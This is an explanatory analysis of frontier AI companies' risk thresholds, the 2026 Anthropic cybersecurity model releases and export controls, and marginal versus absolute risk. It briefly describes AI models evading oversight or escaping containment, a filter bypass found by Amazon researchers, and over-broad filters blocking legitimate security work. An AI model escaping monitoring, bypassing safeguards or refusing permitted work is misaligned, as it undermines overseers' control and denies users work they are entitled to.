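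The thresholds for entirely new weapons differ more. OpenAI's Critical level applies if a model enables an expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous agents on an American government list, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the attackers in more detail, but OpenAI's threshold also covers a model that needs no human team.

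The thresholds for AI research are the most exact, but they still differ between companies. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is the doubled pace of progress described earlier, provided that automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. In its example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so doubling the pace would give 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. A model that tripled the pace of progress could exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speed that OpenAI requires, though the two companies measure from different starting points.

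Anthropic has acknowledged that even this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress declined enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The clarification is reasonable given that aim, but it means that two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the threshold because of what was happening elsewhere in the field. Google's lower threshold for AI research similarly depends partly on what has already happened, since it applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially sped up.

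### Is manipulation dangerous enough to list?

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's framework, but the company removed it in the 2025 revision, saying that it mostly needed solutions at the level of society and did not fit the new criteria. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

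Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and attention to emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show regulators how it meets their requirements. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and interference in elections. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

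The simplest explanation for the change is legal, though public opinion or new evidence may have played some part. The four risks are the ones in the EU code, and OpenAI states that the governance framework exists to meet baseline legal requirements and that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company can consistently list a risk because a regulator requires it while believing that it belongs elsewhere. OpenAI's practical argument also has some force, because the success of an influence campaign depends heavily on fake accounts, money and an audience. A test of how persuasive a model is in conversation may therefore reveal little about the damage the model would do.

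Google has nevertheless written a threshold for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this threshold exploratory too, and it recommends only moderate protection for the model's weights, partly because such harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold is vague and may not be very useful, but it weakens the argument that nobody can draw one.

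The deeper disagreement is about what counts as harm. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. If a foreign government used AI to swing an election and nobody died, this scale might not capture the damage at all, however serious it was for the country. The EU's definition counts effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole in their own right, and Shevlane and colleagues also included political disruption. Better tests of persuasion would not settle this disagreement, because people who consider a stolen election a catastrophe would still need a scale that can rate it as one.

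### Cyberattacks and the missing row

Six of the seven documents cover cyberattacks. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It meets the Critical threshold if, with tools but without human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also meets the Critical threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

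Google's criterion for a dangerous cyber capability is that it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy in 2026, and none of the policy's four thresholds covers them.

Yet Anthropic restricts cyber capabilities more visibly than almost anything else. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of greater access. The company also says in its policy that it considers risks other than catastrophic ones important, and that it deals with them through its usage rules and its research on social effects. The missing row is therefore not evidence that Anthropic considers hacking safe.

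Anthropic's definition of catastrophe may explain the omission, since it refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, are far less severe. Victims can often restore their systems, and defenders can repair the flaw. Similarly, Google recommends the same moderate level of protection for models that reach its cyber threshold because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage if such a model leaks.

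OpenAI makes a good argument on the other side in its framework. A model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods might bypass the monitoring and isolated environments meant to contain it. OpenAI would then be less able to track or reduce every other risk. On this view hacking, like self-improvement, belongs on the list even if no single attack would be catastrophic. Anthropic's row on sabotage covers part of the same danger, but it concerns AI systems that already have extensive access to sensitive assets. It doesn't directly address a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital.

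Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering at least the threat models in the table. Because the table has no row for cyberattacks, the reports may cover them but don't have to. Changes to the policy need the board's approval and appear in a public changelog, but the policy requires neither for a change in how strictly the company blocks hacking requests. Outsiders can see that Anthropic is cautious now, but they have fewer commitments to hold it to later.

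Anthropic does cover cyberattacks in another document, the compliance framework it published in December 2025 for California's law. Like OpenAI, it keeps one list of the dangers it thinks deserve the most attention and another for regulators. Each company's list for regulators includes something it left off the first.

### How large is severe?

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for harm than the two states do. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times for money. OpenAI and the states also weigh casualties against money differently. Dividing the dollars by the people gives about $100 million per casualty for OpenAI and $20 million for the states. Neither intended these figures as an exchange rate, and OpenAI's are only orders of magnitude. But any framework that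 covers both lives and property implies some rate, and no one has defended either of these.

Anthropic gives almost no numbers. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and deals with laws such as SB 53 separately. Its most concrete standard is a comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions of people, and it applies only to novel weapons. Google gives no figure.

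The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. A company that falls under California's definition has to publish how it assesses and manages the risk. Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold means stopping development. Someone could consistently support both figures, because it makes sense to require a report about a possible accident that would kill 60 people without requiring the same response as for a pandemic.

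A lower figure doesn't always mean broader coverage, however, because the definitions also differ in which routes to harm they count. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into several hospitals, with gang members directing the attack throughout, and 60 patients die. The deaths exceed California's figure, but the state's route for cyberattacks requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so the attack would fall outside the definition unless another route applied. OpenAI's cyber category includes attacks that people carry out with a model's help, so it could cover an attack of this type if it were large enough.

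Small differences in wording can also change which incidents count. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, but OpenAI's governance framework paraphrases the standard as "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in damage. An incident with ten deaths and 60 serious injuries would meet the state's figure but not OpenAI's fatality figure. OpenAI gives its figures as an example within a broader definition, so the difference may not matter in practice, but it shows how easily a standard can change when someone copies it from one document to another.

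### How precise are the thresholds?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, quantified this vagueness by scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The study adapted these criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

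Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores were low partly because companies had not adopted practices already in use at others.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest on thresholds described in words, with 50% each. Google DeepMind received 25%, partly because it set only one level for most risks. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on thresholds with numbers. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift that meant. The researchers singled out OpenAI's threshold of AI progress in one-fifth of the time as a rare example of a measurable threshold.

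Companies were even less precise about how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest on this, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for instance, says how many deaths it counts as severe harm, but not what probability of them it would accept. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed.

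The study has limitations, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. They scored what companies had written down rather than what they did. They also measured whether a commitment was present rather than whether it was good, so a company could score well by setting a precise threshold that was far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Some of the scores are already out of date, because Anthropic has since completely rewritten the May 2025 policy that was assessed, and Google added its lower tier after the assessment period ended.

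Precise thresholds can also be awkward for companies, because they make it obvious when a company has crossed one. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, released the following month, no longer contained them. The study doesn't establish why xAI removed them, but a company that expects to pass a threshold soon has an incentive to describe it loosely. Companies can also have better reasons to be vague. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a precise threshold based on a poor test could be worse than an honest but vague description.

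### What the lists share

The seven documents agree on more than these disputes suggest. All of them include biological weapons and some way people could lose control of AI, whether through sabotage, evasion of oversight or research that moves too fast to supervise. All but one cover cyberattacks. None treats a general ability such as reasoning as dangerous by itself. Each entry describes how a model's capability could lead to a large harm, usually through a person who could not have caused it without the model's help or a system acting without supervision.

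They also rely on similar qualifiers, requiring that help be "meaningful", uplift "sufficient" and acceleration "substantial". These words allow companies and governments to agree on a text while expecting different things from it.

The seven groups read one another's work, so their agreement on a short list is weaker evidence that the list is right, and that nothing important is missing, than if they had studied the problem separately. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework, and Google cites OpenAI, Anthropic and METR among its influences. OpenAI's document for regulators takes its four risks from the EU code, which drew on company practice, and New York revised its law to match California's. This overlap does make it easier to build a common list. However, SaferAI's researchers found almost no company with a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

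## Capabilities that protect and harm: the cybersecurity decisions of 2026

Six of the seven documents list cyberattacks as a danger, but people who protect computers need many of the same skills as people who break into them. In 2026 Anthropic and the United States government each had to decide who could use an AI model with those skills, and for part of June they disagreed.

### One finding, two uses

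Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can both protect and harm. Suppose a model reads the code of a video player and reports that one function copies data without checking that it will fit. A programmer can use the report to fix the function, and a criminal can use it to plan an attack. Nobody can tell from the report's content whether it will do good or harm, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next.

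According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's filters treat a request to build a chain of attacks as harmful, but a request to find flaws as ambiguous. Public warnings about flaws are also ambiguous, because users learn from them what to repair and attackers learn where to look on machines that have not yet been repaired.

Developers can't easily remove the skill either. Anthropic attributes its models' hacking ability to their general strength in coding and reasoning, so a model that was much worse at finding flaws would probably also be a worse programmer.

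### What decides who gains

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides put in more effort, which is roughly what better AI tools allow them to do. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side searches at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the number it can expect to end up with is:

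E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides search equally hard. If each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. More searching helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later it helps defenders, because they have missed few flaws.

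In this formula, a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, someone has to write a software fix, called a patch, and users have to install it. If defenders patch only a share p of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them, D in the formula becomes pD. With equal effort, the attacker's total then peaks when each side has found N/(2p) flaws. If defenders patch less than half of what they find in time, that is more flaws than exist, so better search tools on both sides would keep helping attackers.

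| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch half | If they patch one in seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

The calculation is crude, partly because it ignores the new flaws that programmers add while everyone is searching. But it shows why the speed of patching can matter more than the quality of the search.

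It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The formula assumes that their discoveries are unrelated. If they use similar tools, their discoveries will probably overlap more, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours defenders, who can fix the flaws that attackers would have found. But they also note Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders are unlikely to find a flaw that an attacker has also found, which would make much defensive searching pointless. The best data available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively. Those data predate AI models that can search large amounts of code, and two copies of one model may well find more of the same flaws than two human experts would.

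A head start can help defenders even if attackers later get the same tool. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied when publishing risky research does more for attackers than for defenders. They asked whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they could put it to use, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence spreads. Software does well on the last two questions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. (Some viruses are worse still, because nobody has a vaccine.)

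Security researchers therefore usually tell a software maker about a flaw first and the public later, often after 90 days. A developer that gives a flaw-finding model to defenders before releasing it applies the same idea on a much larger scale.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a disclosure most helps people who have the skill to use the information but could not have discovered it themselves. A model that both finds a flaw and writes the attack lowers the skill needed to exploit the flaw, so more people fall into this group.

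Defenders also have to use their head start. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result assumes companies will invest in defence. For example, a patch doesn't help a small hospital with old software if the hospital never installs it.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without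 detecting it.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared some would be less careful with them. It also thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release. So it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The organisations were to look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before attackers had anything comparable.

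This plan made sense only if attackers could not already find the same flaws with other models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested this in May. The researchers gave other frontier models three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with the right file already selected. The models missed most of the flaws. The researchers used one fixed set-up and did not claim that the models would fail in every other. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic had a real lead at the time, and that defenders using ordinary models would have missed much of what an attacker with a Mythos-class model could find.

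Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in these projects. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the partners' total contained as much error, a little over 6,000 of their 10,000 flaws would be serious.

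Patching went much more slowly. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in seven. Some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The table above shows how badly defenders would do if that rate lasted, but the rate was probably at a low point. Most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure window, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches released without public notice. Companies repairing their own code were quicker. Business customers using a weaker public model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

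*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly emphasises whether AI lowers the cost of confirmed findings and patches faster than organisations can check and distribute them. It treats a single restricted model as only part of that change.

The best evidence on the results so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026). Disclosures of flaws increased after Project Glasswing began, but software makers took no longer to fix reported flaws. Fewer flaws were already under attack when they became public. These are the most dangerous, because they stay open for a median of nine days and an average of 34 even after someone detects an attack. Chinese firms, which could use only weaker models, showed no change in their disclosures, so a worldwide trend is a less likely explanation.

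This is what one would expect if defenders were getting to flaws first. It isn't proof, since the data leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept quiet about, as well as flaws still waiting for a public notice. The figures from May suggested that the flood of reports might overwhelm software makers, but that does not seem to have happened.

### One model in two forms

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. It also wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either.

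A week later it released one, selling the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters that passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of vetted users. Dianne Penn, who manages products and research at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and that testers from government and industry spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. This may explain the change, though it seemed very sudden from outside the company.

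Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

The next day officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

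On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

### The government's reasons

The government did not publish the order or officially explain it at the time. The reasons given for it vary, and they come from copies of the letter that reporters obtained, from officials who mostly spoke anonymously, and from later testimony to Congress.

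Lutnick's letter gave as its reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) instead emphasised the government's need for time. On this account, the report of a bypass had alarmed the administration, and the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had made much the same argument for Project Glasswing in April, except that the defender needing a head start was now the government.

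Other officials stressed the seriousness of the bypass, telling Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. People close to the company denied this, saying that the officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report for Politico that the White House consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt that it had "proof".

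In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the technical assessment, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers at the center tested its original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's testers thought better of the safeguards than the order implied, though even very strong safeguards can have a significant gap.

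### What the two sides disagreed about

Neither side doubted that the underlying model could be dangerous, and Anthropic had been saying so since April. The capability alone cannot explain the government's decisions. The government first allowed back Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, and by the end of June it had lifted the controls on both versions of the same model. The model's hacking ability had not changed between 12 and 30 June, but the filters had improved, the government had approved some of the users, and Anthropic had made promises about monitoring and cooperation.

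Capability still helped decide which models got this attention. In the same month, OpenAI showed officials what its new GPT-5.6 could do and, at their request, released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe this release, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it without naming the company.

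Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with other models. After Amazon's researchers got past the filters, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models that were already public. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the demonstration code could do so, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could run the same tests.

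The tests are good evidence that the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have produced, because solving an easy problem reveals little about a strong model's limits. If the officials who spoke to Fox Business were right that the bypass opened up the model's full abilities, the comparison with Haiku would hardly matter. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour, and that no tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range.

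So the two sides disagreed about how much more a determined attacker could have got out of Fable 5 by the same route, which someone could have tested. The public evidence favours Anthropic. Officials did not publicly point to anything the bypass had produced that a weaker model could not, and they lifted the controls after the company had trained a filter against that particular technique. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department for its technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Such evidence could still change that conclusion.

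Shevlane and Dafoe would be wary of one version of Anthropic's argument. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and not excuse a risky publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing.

Most of the dispute was about how strong safeguards have to be. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted filters nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no AI model has such filters and that nobody knows how to build them. Anthropic had the more modest aim of ensuring that bypasses were either narrow or required a lot of resources, while watching for misuse and stopping it quickly. Fable 5 failed the government's reported standard, as would every other public model, but a narrow bypass within two days of release was more or less what one should expect under Anthropic's. The two sides had not agreed on a standard before the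 launch. An executive order of 2 June had asked for voluntary testing and avoided licences. Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of bypasses only after the restriction.

They also disagreed about who should choose the users. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 further organisations for Mythos, to which Anthropic later added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company once the government asked. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the bypass may have prompted the order without being its only cause. Relations were also bad because Anthropic had refused earlier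 in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this led some to suspect the government was singling the company out.

The order was a clumsy way to deal with any of these concerns because it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether they mean harm. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that, under three opinions the Commerce Department had issued since 2009, using software over the internet without receiving its code does not count as an export.

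### The cost of caution

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin makes many bypasses less serious, because someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

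Within three days many users had complained that the filters were too broad. Penn had warned in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model, and Anthropic expected this to become less common as testing continued. The restriction made it more common instead. The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so it is hard to know how much harmless work the filter disrupts.

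Even a good filter could block many honest requests, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people ask a model to look for flaws and 100 of them mean harm. One filter stops 90 of the 100 and blocks 10,000 honest requests. A stricter one stops 99 and blocks 50,000. The stricter filter stops nine more attackers but blocks 40,000 more honest requests, or about 4,400 for each additional attacker. That is probably worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a power grid, but it achieves very little if all nine could have got the same help from an older model.

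Some of those honest requests would have led to repairs, so blocking them also makes software less safe. Security professionals made this argument against the June order, and more than 80 of them signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to reverse it. Two days later, nearly 150 had signed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes the letter's claim that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Some signatories worked for companies that wanted the models back for their own use, but those companies also write and maintain much of the software that needs repairing.

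The main alternative to blocking requests is trusted access, in which a developer gives a capability to vetted users and a restricted version to everyone else. Project Glasswing worked this way, and on 6 October Anthropic merged it into its wider programme for security professionals, which now offers a newer Mythos model. Vetting helps because a request to find a flaw looks the same whoever sends it. But it is slow and favours large organisations that can prove who they are over the volunteers who maintain much open-source code. By early June Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, and it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

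## Dangerous compared with what: absolute and marginal risk

Vetting users does little good if the people a developer turns away can get the same help elsewhere. How much danger a model adds depends on what people could do without it, and companies define that baseline differently.

Absolute risk is the chance of a given harm with the system in use. Marginal risk is the part of that chance that the system adds:

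absolute risk = P(harm with the system)

marginal risk = P(harm with the system) − P(harm without the system)

Both formulas cover the same harm over the same period, with whatever safeguards the system has.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some disaster would be 1.00% if nobody had advanced AI, and is 1.45% with the models that rivals already sell. A company then releases a new model, and the chance rises to 1.50%, which is the absolute risk. The marginal risk is 0.50 percentage points compared with a world without advanced AI, but only 0.05 points compared with the day before the release. If the company had promised not to add more than 0.1 points, whether it had kept its promise would depend on the baseline.

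The larger figure overstates the new model's effect, because rivals' models account for 0.45 of the 0.50 points. In practice, a developer using an old baseline usually tests only its own model against the old tools. If all the models offer similar help, this test will still give a much larger figure than 0.05.

### Which baselines companies use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models.

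| What "without it" means | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | OpenAI's "net new" criterion and its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons |
| The best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, as an example |
| OpenAI's own research in 2024 | OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement |
| What is available now, including other models | Microsoft's 2025 framework, probably Amazon's, Google's security recommendations of September 2025, and special provisions at OpenAI and Anthropic |

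*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups baselines for marginal risk into "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. "Pre-AI" is a loose label, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used.

One company can reasonably use both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separates two decisions. A developer first decides whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm, and later whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 for the first decision, but may take rivals' models into account for the second.

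Meta's 2025 framework set an unusually demanding test. According to Williams and colleagues, a model met its critical threshold only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would exempt two equally dangerous models once both were available, because neither would be necessary for the disaster. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test.

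### The case for counting only what a model adds

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in a debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called it the critical question in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. They named two baselines, closed models and older technology, and said there was little evidence on either.

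Some of the same researchers developed the argument the following year in *Position* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which proposed six steps for assessing a threat: describe it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions. Their summary for Stanford HAI, a university research institute, used an MIT study as a cautionary example of research that does not compare open models with closed ones or with web search. If people can already find instructions with a search engine, a model's ability to recite them shows little about how much risk its release would add.

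Kapoor and colleagues concluded that marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to judge it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They were writing about much weaker models than those of late 2026, so their findings have dated more than their method. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applied a similar method to hacking, dividing an attack into seven steps and examining what AI added to each.

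The best argument for marginal analysis is that a decision should depend on what it can change. In the invented example, cancelling the release would prevent 0.05 points of risk and leave the other 1.45. The company might do more good by helping hospitals repair their software. A rule based only on total risk could require expensive safeguards that protected almost nobody.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so there are few data for estimating their absolute probability, but an uplift trial can measure how much a model helps people. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often cannot establish how often the process or the AI is right, but they can still compare the two. However, turning a trial's result into 0.05 points of yearly risk requires an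 estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, as with Google's threshold for biological weapons.

Older industries use comparisons too. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A new signalling system normally replaces the old one, so the railway does not end up with the risks of both, but a new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market and can add to their risks.

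### How small additions accumulate

Suppose every company in the example follows the same rule and releases a model only if it adds no more than 0.1 points to the current risk. Twenty releases that each add 0.05 points would all comply, but together they would raise the yearly chance of disaster from 1.45% to 2.45%. That increase is as large as the entire risk in the world without advanced AI. A limit fixed at one point above that world's risk would have allowed the first eleven releases and blocked the twelfth.

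Each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges that its own members' methods could lead to it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern.

The problem gets worse if the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. If each release may raise the current chance by 5%, the allowed increase grows with the risk, and twenty releases at the limit would raise the chance from 1.45% to about 3.85%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives another reason to avoid relative limits, since the same percentage increase means many more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

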